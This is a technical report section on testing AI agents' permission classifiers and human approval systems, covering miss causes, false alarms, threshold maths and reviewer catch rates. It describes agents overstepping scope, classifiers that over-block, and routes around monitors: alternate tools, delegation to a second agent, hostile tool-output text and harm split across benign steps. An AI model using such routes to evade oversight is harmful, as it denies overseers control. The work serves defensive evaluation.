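A tester can check the classifier's reach by picking one dangerous outcome, such as deleting a particular file, and attempting it by every available method: the edit tool, a shell command, a short script and a second agent. Any method that leaves no verdict in the log bypasses the classifier. The deployer can close some of these gaps with rules that deny an action or require a person's approval. Anthropic applies these rules before the classifier and notes that deny rules hold in every mode, even with permission checks off. But a rule for one tool may leave the others open, so the tester should repeat the test after each new rule.

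### Facts the classifier lacked

A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's identifier. The job's owner appears in the output of an earlier query, which the classifiers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read. Yang and colleagues had several models judge the same cancellations with different information. Given the original requests, the models missed 55% of the out-of-scope cancellations. When told the permitted scope, they still missed 60%, because they couldn't tell whose jobs were being cancelled. When given both the scope and the tool outputs, they missed only 4%.

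A tester who had added only the scope would have wrongly concluded that missing information wasn't the problem. Adding only facts can mislead too. Across all tasks, adding tool outputs and the current details of each object, without the scope, cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. The tester should therefore try the scope alone, the facts alone, and both together.

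Tool outputs can't help the classifier when the fact it lacks is what the command will do. Wu and colleagues tested this problem with 102 pairs of tasks, one dangerous and one safe in each. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in four of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in four of the safe ones. Making the classifier stricter would not have helped it tell the two apart, because they differed only in code it couldn't see.

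To supply the missing fact, Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper, which runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with network access off, and records what the command does.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, protected files read and text printed.
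4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

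The researchers also varied what the approving model saw.

| Information given to the model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. Showing the approving model these predictions prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed effects, so prediction would have ranked first in a test without safe twins. But the approving model still blocked most of the safe twins when it saw predictions, including every one whose code was a compiled program that the predicting model couldn't read.

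When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, the share of tasks ending in harm also fell, from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The gain on SABER is probably more typical, since Wu and colleagues built the other test around hidden effects. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container where it first runs a command, so it has to keep the network off. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox or delay its harm.

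Showing the classifier everything is risky because tool outputs may contain hostile instructions. Anthropic hides these outputs so that the instructions can't influence the verdict, and accepts that the classifier then can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers have misled such classifiers into approving commands. Yang and colleagues put no hostile text in the classifier's inputs, so the 4% miss rate might not hold against an attacker who can write in a job's description.

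A compromise is to have the system look up a few specific facts itself. Anthropic now gives its classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public, private or trusted. An attacker has much less room to write instructions in fields like these than in a full web page. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such facts can help. Once the scope was stated, adding each object's current owner and status to the tool outputs cut the overall miss rate from 2% to 1%. But they did not test those details without the tool outputs, which is the setup a deployer worried about hostile text would want.

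### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a project). The agent tried to force-push, and the classifier took the request as permission.

To confirm this cause, a tester can delete the sentence that the classifier relied on, or replace it with an unrelated request, and resubmit the action. If the classifier now flags the action, the original sentence had wrongly led it to allow the action. The tester should also try a request that explicitly orders the force-push, to check that the classifier allows it when the user has agreed. In a two-stage system, testers can find candidates by searching the log for actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared with a reason that mentions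 the user's wishes.

These cases can look like the ones with missing facts, but here a careful person who saw only the classifier's input could tell that the action went too far. For example, they could see that "Clean up the PR" doesn't mention force-pushing, whereas they couldn't know that a job belongs to a colleague if the input doesn't name its owner.

Anthropic tried hiding the user's messages from the classifier, so that it saw only the agent's tool calls. This version missed fewer dangerous actions than any other, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so hiding the messages is not a solution.

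Dangerous actions can also get through when one agent delegates part of a task to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so whatever the first agent decided to do looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instructions before the handover, when the classifier can still detect that the idea came from an agent. The classifier also checks the second agent's actions when the results come back, but a flag at that point only adds a warning. A tester can submit the same action through the main agent and through a second agent. If the classifier misses it only when it goes through the second agent, the handover is probably the cause.

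Rewording the classifier's instructions didn't work for Anthropic, but a deployer can narrow the problem by requiring explicit approval for a short list of operations, such as force-pushes and production deletions, or by forbidding them in auto mode.

### Unauthorised actions passed as minor

Some classifiers rate authorisation and risk separately, so a tester can see how each rating affected the verdict. Yang and colleagues had complete Codex ratings for 84 out-of-scope actions, each judged once with the original request and once with the permitted scope stated.

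| Codex's rating | Original: approved | Original: blocked | Scope stated: approved | Scope stated: blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authorised | 74 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Low authorisation, medium risk | 3 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Low authorisation, high risk | 0 | 7 | 0 | 46 |
| Authorisation not rated, high risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the original requests, Codex wrongly approved 77 actions and rated 74 of them as authorised. Stating the scope corrected most of those ratings, but 22 misses remained. In 16 of them, Codex rated the authorisation as weak but still approved the action. Its reasons in 15 of those 16 cases included that the action was reversible, limited or small.

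Whether these are errors depends on the written definition. A deployer who cares only about serious damage may accept a small, reversible overstep. A deployer who wants agents to stay within their permissions should have the system block every action with a low authorisation rating. That rule would have missed 6 of these 84 actions (7%) instead of 22. It might also block many legitimate actions whose authorisation Codex had underrated, so the deployer should test it on authorised actions before adopting it.

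### Harm that builds up over several steps

Suppose an agent deletes an old backup each time it runs out of disk space, until none are left. A classifier that doesn't check whether other backups remain might rate each deletion as low-risk, but together the deletions destroy the company's only means of recovery.

Tests that label single commands can overlook such cases. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates a whole run, including the final state of the files, data and permissions. *AgentHazard* (2026) pairs each harmful goal with a series of steps that look legitimate individually. Its attacks succeeded in 73.63% of cases when Claude Code ran with the model Qwen3-Coder. That figure measures the agent's behaviour, not a classifier's miss rate, but the same sequences could be used to test a classifier.

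To test whether the classifier misses harm that is spread across several steps, a tester can submit the backup deletions separately and then join them with `&&`, which Anthropic's classifier treats as a single action. If the classifier flags only the joined command, it can detect the harm but doesn't combine the steps when they are submitted separately.

Agents may be harder to stop when they work in small steps. In AmPermBench, auto mode missed 94.4% of dangerous actions (95% interval 83–100%) when the request named a single target and 77.6% (66–89%) when it covered the widest range. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats large batches as risky instead of checking whether each target is permitted. The evidence is weak because the intervals overlap and the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

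One possible fix is to carry information forward from earlier steps. The system in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and keeps the label attached as the data passes through other tools. The system can then detect that a later upload contains a password, even if the upload command doesn't mention one. It blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false alarms, but Fokou built both the system and the evaluation, and the figure covers nine kinds of attack, not just multi-step harm.

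Another repair is to hold back an agent's changes until someone has seen their combined effect. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, does this by keeping the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, and agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In Wu and colleagues' larger test, 35.3% of the tasks still had damage at the end, and in nearly all of those the agent had undone nothing. A user could still have rejected those changes, but neither the user nor the agent can take back a secret that a command has already sent to someone else.

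### Gains that are only refusals

A classifier can appear to improve because it refuses to judge actions. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's classifier to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell only because Claude Code counted the model's refusals as blocks. On 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

If the log separates verdicts from refusals and errors, the tester can report recall both with refusals and errors counted as blocks, as the system treats them, and with only real verdicts counted. If the two figures differ a lot, the next step is to fix the failures and rerun the test. A small format change may be enough to fix them, so Yang and colleagues also tried a version for Opus 5.5 with one field renamed.

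Frequent blocking can be just as misleading when the verdicts are real. On Wu and colleagues' hidden-harm tasks, a guardrail model called TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of the commands it checked. But it blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked the matching command in the safe twins at the same rate. Most of the commands it blocked were other ones, and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

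### Why classifiers block harmless actions

It is also useful to sort false alarms in the same way, partly because many have the same causes as misses. For example, a classifier without information about who owns a job may flag a safe action or miss a dangerous one. In Yang and colleagues' common procedure, stating the scope reduced false alarms from 25% to 9%. Adding tool outputs and object details to the original requests reduced them to 16% but didn't reduce misses overall.

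Other false alarms come from how a command is written. When Wu and colleagues showed a model only the command, it blocked every safe twin that ran a script or compiled program directly. It blocked 11.5% of the twins that ran the same operations through a build file, and none that used a build file with a chain of scripts. The operations were all harmless, so the model was reacting to how the command looked. Grouping false alarms by type of command as well as by task would reveal this pattern.

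High stakes can also make a classifier too cautious. In AmPermBench, 13 of auto mode's 22 false alarms came from restarting services, and many of the blocked commands were authorised restarts in production. The agent often retried them one at a time, so one mistaken judgement could produce several false alarms. Ji and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm such actions instead of refusing them. When false alarms involve a company's own servers or storage, it is usually better to add those systems to the classifier's trusted list.

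Some false alarms remain even when the rules are clear. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 37% of the authorised actions before the researchers stated the scope and 38% afterwards. A tester who sees this should try supplying tool outputs next. If that doesn't help either, the remaining options are to switch models or raise the threshold.

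## Setting the threshold against the number of requests

Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions run. A deployer can estimate both effects in advance, because the number of approval requests depends on just three rates:

requests = actions × (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

The first term gives the dangerous actions that the classifier flags, and the second gives the false alarms. Precision is the first term divided by the sum of the two.

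### What one more catch costs

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and every flagged action goes to a person. Anthropic's March test provides rates for a classifier's quick first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 93.4% | 83% |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
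| Requests | 858 | 48 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The first stage alone catches about one more dangerous action and makes about 810 more requests, which is roughly 780 more requests for each extra dangerous action caught. At 30 seconds per request, a person would need six and a half hours to review those 780 requests.

This estimate is rough because it combines false-alarm rates from employees' ordinary tool calls, recall figures from 52 recorded incidents, and an assumed prevalence. The difference in recall is only five or six of those incidents. If the true difference were half as large, catching one more dangerous action would take about 1,560 additional requests.

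Prevalence matters even more. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the same rates give very different results.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions caught | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Requests | 851 | 41 |
| Precision | 0.11% | 2.0% |

There are 90% fewer dangerous actions, but the number of requests has hardly changed because nearly all the requests were already false alarms. Catching one more dangerous action therefore now takes about 7,800 more requests.

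False alarms are less disruptive in Claude Code itself, where the agent usually tries again, but the prompts return after 20 blocks in a session. Harmless work would reach that limit after an average of about 235 checked actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, or about 5,000 at 0.4%.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same arithmetic for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records and two attempted break-ins a day. Each attempt left traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 came from an attempted break-in.

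| Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Cutting recall by almost a third barely changed precision, but a higher false-alarm rate greatly reduced it. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

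Agent actions have the same problem. For half of the flags from a classifier with 83% recall to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08% if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about 0.008% if one in 10,000 is. Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is about 5 times too high in the first case and about 50 times too high in the second.

But an approval system may work even if fewer than half its flags are correct. With a precision of 17%, about one request in six concerns a dangerous action, which may be acceptable if people can judge each request in a few seconds. At 2%, only about one in 50 does, and a reviewer could go for days without seeing a request worth rejecting.

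Precision also falls when the agent improves. If a new model oversteps a tenth as often, precision in the example drops from 17% to 2% even though the classifier hasn't changed. A deployer who tracks only precision would think the classifier had got worse.

### Few requests don't show high recall

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to 3, a factor of 240. Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold and note that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox setup.

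That is a large saving, but it is no evidence that the reviewer catches dangerous actions. Suppose all 7 actions that Auto-review denied were dangerous. The number of dangerous actions among the 713 approved ones then depends entirely on recall:

missed = 7 × (1 − recall) / recall

| Recall in live use | Dangerous actions approved | Requests to the user |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90.3% | 0.8 | 3 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
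| 30% | 16 | 3 |

OpenAI measured the 90.3% on synthetic oversteps, and the snapshot doesn't show whether it holds for real ones. The user's experience would be the same in all three cases. A less sensitive reviewer can even seem better, because every dangerous action it misses is one fewer interruption.

### Moving along the curve

To set a threshold, a deployer needs a risk score for each action. Each possible threshold gives a recall and a false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, so catching more dangerous actions at the same false-alarm rate requires a better classifier or better information.

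Some classifiers return only a verdict, so their developers have to adjust the trade-off in other ways. Anthropic instructed the first stage to err towards blocking. *StepSafe* (2026) adjusted the training of a monitor that checks an agent's steps. When it raised the reward from 1 to 1.25 for correctly letting harmless steps continue, the monitor's utility score rose from 80.0 to 84.3, but the success rate of attacks also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%.

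Two classifiers are therefore hard to compare unless one of their error rates is the same. If one has higher recall and the other has fewer false alarms, the difference may only reflect where each developer set the threshold. StepGuard, a rival monitor, had a utility score of 78.5 and let 32.7% of attacks succeed. The retrained StepSafe let through almost the same share with a utility score 5.8 points higher, which is good evidence that it is the better monitor on that test.

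### A fixed number of requests

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to base it on the number of requests people can handle. Suppose a team has time to review 50 requests a day and its agents propose 10,000 actions a day. The team can run the classifier on a month of past actions and set the threshold at the score that an average of 50 actions a day exceeded. This requires no labels, so the team can do it before collecting any dangerous cases.

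The daily number will still vary. If flags were independent, it would be between about 36 and 64 on 95% of days. Real flags cluster, because one task can produce a run of similar actions, so the team should expect some busier days.

The weakness of this method is that nobody chooses the recall. If the agents' workload doubles to 20,000 actions a day, the team must cut the false-alarm rate from about 0.4% to under 0.2% to keep to 50 requests. It has to raise the threshold to do that, which will probably lower recall without anyone deciding to accept more risk. A team with a fixed request budget should therefore measure recall again whenever it raises the threshold.

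An agent can also look for information itself before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a requirement for its task and can either keep searching for it or ask a busy person. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. In an approval system, the agent could similarly look up who owns a file before asking whether to delete it.

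### A minimum recall

A deployer can instead decide that the classifier may miss at most, say, 10% of dangerous actions. It can then score a set of dangerous test cases and choose the highest threshold that misses no more than 10% of them, which allows 5 misses in 52 cases. Because the threshold is chosen to fit those cases, it will on average miss a slightly larger share of new ones.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a correction for this. For a classifier that either catches or misses each case, it amounts to adding one imaginary miss:

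(misses + 1) / (cases + 1) ≤ allowed miss rate

With 52 cases and a limit of 10%, the threshold can miss 4 cases (5/53 = 9.4%) but not 5 (6/53 = 11.3%). With a limit of 5%, it can miss only one. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 cases, because with 52, even a threshold that misses none gives 1/53, or 1.9%.

A threshold chosen this way provably keeps the expected miss rate within the limit, however good or bad the classifier's scores are. In a test on images of growths in the gut, the limit was 10% on the share of each growth that the system missed. The average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

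The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of test cases. For any one set of 52, there is about a 40% chance that the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is above 10%. A deployer who wants 95% confidence that recall is at least 90% can allow only one miss in 52 cases, instead of the four that the conformal threshold allows. The conformal threshold will produce fewer requests, but it supports a weaker claim.

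The proof also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the test cases and the next dangerous action are equally likely to come in any order, as if someone had shuffled them together. Random splits of one dataset satisfy this assumption, but live traffic may not. The assumption fails if the company connects its agents to a payment system, if a new model oversteps in different ways, or if attackers learn what gets through. If the test cases are incidents that somebody happened to notice, the assumption is doubtful from the start.

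Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the miss rate can rise after such a change by at most the sum of the total variation distances for all the test cases. Total variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new traffic. If the distance is only 0.01 for each of 52 cases, the guaranteed limit rises from 10% to 62%. The actual miss rate would probably be much lower, but a 62% limit is too high to be useful.

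If only the mix of actions has changed, and the deployer knows how it changed, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of test case that have become more common. This can't help with a kind of action that is missing from the test set, so the deployer needs to add test cases for any new tool.

Other researchers have applied the method to agents. *CORA* (2026) uses it to keep the rate of harmful actions by phone agents within a safety budget that the user can set, and it met its target on held-out data. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that one overall limit can hide failures in the most dangerous fields of a tool call, where a field is a part such as the recipient or the text of an email. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow a violation rate of about 8%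 in those fields. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% overall limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked field of this kind.

Their solution is a separate threshold for each kind of field, which has two drawbacks. Rare kinds may not have enough cases. Fields containing credentials had at most 22 in any calibration set, too few for a 1% limit. The stricter thresholds also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With a 1% limit on the fields that determine where an action goes, violations fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but utility was only 9.4% to 14.9%. Those figures came from a diagnostic score that had access to the attacker's text, which a real classifier wouldn't have.

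A deployer also needs to check which actions the limit's percentage is based on. Rahman and colleagues count violations among all fields, including harmless ones, and attackers had targeted roughly 85% to 94% of the relevant fields in their tests. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that flags nothing will meet a 1% limit measured this way. The limit should apply to the percentage of dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

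### The cost of asking and the cost of harm

A deployer who can put a rough price on both kinds of mistake can calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous action runs, and c the cost of asking a person. Letting the action run has an expected cost of pL. Asking costs c, and a perfect reviewer then rejects every dangerous action and approves every harmless one, so there is no further loss. Asking is cheaper when:

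pL > c, or p > c / L

If a request takes $1 of someone's time and the loss would be $500, the system should ask whenever the probability of harm is above 0.2%. If the loss would be $50,000, it should ask at anything above 0.002%, or one in 50,000. (With a reviewer who makes mistakes, asking prevents less harm, so the threshold should be higher.)

Using one threshold for every action works poorly when the possible losses differ widely. A 1% chance of wrongly deleting a scratch file worth $5 doesn't justify an approval request that costs $1, but a 1% chance of wrongly deleting a customer database does.

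The engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. A machine could leave a doubtful character for a person to read, which became known as the reject option. Chow showed that the machine should do this when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from rejecting a character divided by the loss from misreading one.

An agent system has two ways to act without asking, since it can run the action or block it. If F is the cost of blocking a harmless action, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Asking is then the cheapest choice when:

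c / L < p < 1 − c / F

Suppose a question costs $1 (c), a dangerous action that runs costs $500 (L) and a needless block costs $10 (F). The system should then run actions with less than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, block those above 90% and ask about the rest. If a needless block costs less than a question, because the agent finds another way to do the task, the system should never ask. This is a good argument for blocking first, as Claude Code and Codex do, but only where the agent usually recovers from a block without help.

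These rules need probabilities that are correct for live traffic. A classifier calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are dangerous will give probabilities that are far too high when only one in 1,000 is. If nothing differs except the mix, the deployer can correct the probabilities using odds, where the odds of an event are p / (1 − p):

live odds = test odds × (odds of danger in live traffic / odds of danger in the test)

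A score of 50% on the balanced test then corresponds to a 0.1% probability in live use that the action is dangerous. To request approval for every action whose live probability is above 0.2%, the deployer should set the threshold at a test score of about 67%. Setting it at 0.2% on the uncorrected scores would flag far too many actions.

Without reliable probabilities, the deployer can apply the cost rule to groups of actions. The 810 extra requests from Anthropic's first stage include about one dangerous action, or 0.13%. If a request costs $1 and a loss costs $500, the threshold is 0.2%, so the extra requests aren't worth making. The first stage's overall precision of 1.1% is above the threshold only because it also counts the requests that both stages would make. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the extra requests are worth making only if the average loss they prevent is above about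 $7,800.

The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate, and an error in it changes the threshold by the same factor. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses a rule that depends less on it. The agent acts only if both the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from holding back and the probability of a loss above a fixed size is below a set limit. A company may be able to agree on the largest acceptable chance of losing its production database even if it can't estimate how much that would cost.

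The simple rule also treats each action separately, although one mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent whose actions all carry the same expected harm. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, some review can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from a single action is less than the review cost. In one example, the harm was a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy was to review about a fifth of actions.

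### Execute, ask or refuse

Safety Sentry, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on their labelled actions, gives each of its three options (execute, ask or refuse) a probability and refuses if refusal is the most likely. Otherwise it compares the other two:

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The system executes the action if q is at or above the threshold and asks if q is below it, so a higher threshold produces more questions. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into an approval, so a deployer can lower it to reduce questions without weakening the refusals.

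Chen and colleagues measure two errors. The over-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "execute" for which the model asks anyway, and the under-ask rate is the share labelled "ask" that it executes. They define three settings:

- The autonomous setting uses a low threshold that keeps the over-ask rate at or below 5%.
- The balanced setting minimises the sum of the two rates. Its threshold is 0.68, with an over-ask rate of 5.05% and an under-ask rate of 4.96%.
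- The conservative setting uses a high threshold that keeps the under-ask rate at or below 5%.

The balanced setting already meets the conservative limit and exceeds the autonomous limit by only 0.05 percentage points. Choosing the 0.68 threshold on the test set could have made the results look too good, but the effect seems small. When the researchers chose the threshold on separate data, they got 0.65, with an over-ask rate of 4.63% and an under-ask rate of 5.12%.

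The same test shows that a small number of questions can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3, a general model without this training, had the lowest over-ask rate of any model, at 3.70%, but it also executed 57.79% of the actions it should have asked about.

The balanced threshold was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These differences mainly reflect how the model scores actions on each service, because the balanced setting weights the two error rates equally and ignores losses. Chen and colleagues instead present them as riskier services settling at more cautious thresholds. A wrongly exposed password usually does more harm than a wrongly edited ticket, and a deployer who accounts for this may want a threshold above 0.78 for the password manager.

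The test results also don't show what share of live requests will be justified. The correct answer was "execute" for 38.2% of the test actions, "ask" for 34.0% and "refuse" for 27.7%. Leaving aside refusals, about 94% of the model's questions on this mix would be justified. If only 1% of 10,000 live actions called for a question and the rest should run without one, a model with the same error rates would ask about 95 of the 100 actions that need a question and about 500 of the 9,900 that don't, so only 16% of its questions would be justified.

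Error rates can also change with the service: on an email service that the researchers had kept out of training, the over-ask rate rose to 16.49% and the under-ask rate to 7.69%. These figures are imprecise because the test included only 198 actions from that service. Still, an over-ask rate that high would mean more than 1,600 needless questions in 10,000 harmless actions. A deployer connecting a new service should measure the over-ask rate on its ordinary traffic before turning the questions on.

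### Fewer requests at the same recall

Changing the threshold trades missed dangerous actions for unnecessary approval requests, or the reverse. A deployer can often do better by changing what agents can do, so that fewer harmless actions need a check.

A sandbox reduces requests the most. It spared about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot from review. If too many routine actions still need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. It suggests letting the agent write to specific extra folders, such as a scratch directory, and allowing precise commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than every command that begins with `python`.

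In its own offices, OpenAI (2026) allows an AI agent to run commands that only display proposed code changes or server status. The agent can contact a list of expected websites without asking, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and can't reach blocked ones.

Such rules don't change the classifier's recall, but a careless one reduces reach. Suppose a new rule removes 400 of 720 requests but also lets one of the 10 dangerous actions that used to reach the classifier run without a check. Reach for those 10 falls from 100% to 90%, and the stop rate falls in proportion. Before adding a rule, the deployer should check it against every dangerous action in the test set and the incident log.

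Narrower tools can remove the need to ask for approval. An agent that tidies branches through a general shell can also delete remote ones, so its commands need checking. A tool that can delete only local branches whose work is already in the main branch could run without approval. Tools can also reduce the loss from a mistake. If sending deleted files to a recoverable trash folder cuts the loss from a wrong deletion from $500 to $5, the cost rule raises the threshold for asking from 0.2% to 20%.

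Telling the classifier what a user has already approved can also help. Chen and colleagues tested Safety Sentry on pairs of cases in which a stated preference, such as advance approval of a routine task, changed the correct answer. Safety Sentry's accuracy was 88.4% without the preference and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. The preferences must be kept up to date. In a separate test on 100 cases, contradictory or outdated preferences raised the over-ask rate from 10% to 16% and the under-ask rate from 5.71% to 12%.

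A second stage also reduces the number of approval requests, although Anthropic's second stage lowered recall too. Giving the second stage facts the first lacks, such as who owns a file, should help it remove false alarms with fewer mistakes.

The deployer can also restrict which flags the second stage may clear. Suppose a tenth of the first stage's flags, or 86 per 10,000 actions, are for severe operations such as deleting production data. If those go straight to a person and the second stage handles the rest, people will receive about 130 requests per 10,000 actions. That is nearly three times as many as when every flag goes through the second stage, but recall for severe operations stays at about 93%, provided the first stage catches them as reliably as other oversteps.

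## Counting the human reviewer's errors

Sending severe operations straight to a person does no good if the person approves them. The cost rule in the previous section assumed a reviewer who never makes that mistake. Studies of real reviewers have found catch rates from about 5% to 76%, so the reviewer can easily be the weakest part of the system.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

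Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested reviewers in a coding study. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers, whom its chart of the results describes as developers. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

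The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
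| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose the classifier had only flagged these commands and left the decision to the testers. If the testers had behaved the same way, the system would have stopped only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the testers rejected, or 13%. This stop rate is the classifier's recall (89%) times the testers' catch rate (137 of 937, or 14.6%). A perfect classifier would have raised it only to 13.6%.

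The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, rejecting 5% of them (6 of 116) compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Some dangerous commands apparently look harmless to both people and models, so a deployer shouldn't treat the two as independent checks.

Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start.

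### Whether a flag makes people look harder

The 13% figure applies to flagged requests only if people would treat them like any other prompt, and they might not. The testers saw mostly harmless prompts, and nothing marked the dangerous one. Flagged requests are dangerous more often, about one in six in the earlier example, and can come with the classifier's reason. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

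Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it commissioned the study and published it in the announcement of auto mode as the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode rejected in the same sessions. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much of auto mode's advantage came from blocking more commands of every kind.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, and 76.6% said they check risky requests (to write, delete or gain privileges) more carefully. But a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their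 agents wrote, the figure was 61%.

Yan tested flagged requests in an experiment where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group of participants approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. A third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

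| Group | People | Requests per person | Share of overreach requests approved | Share of all overreach blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked about everything | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Asked when the model escalated | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Asked under their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

In the second group, a classifier flagged actions and a person decided whether to approve them. The classifier flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven necessary ones, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 70%. People in this group had 10 requests to answer instead of 18, but they were not noticeably better at judging them. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the group with 18 requests, though that difference could easily be chance.

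Yan's participants still had a catch rate of 54%, four times that of Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Yan's participants saw only a few requests, written in plain language, and most were for overreach. They weren't shown the model's reasons for escalating an action, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasons would have helped.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the second group, 84% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only 30% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Leaving out the airport call raises the group's catch rate from 54% to 60%. The written definition should therefore state whether an informed user's approval makes an action acceptable. If it does, an approval should count towards the catch rate for permission errors only if the user would regret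 it or had no authority to give it.

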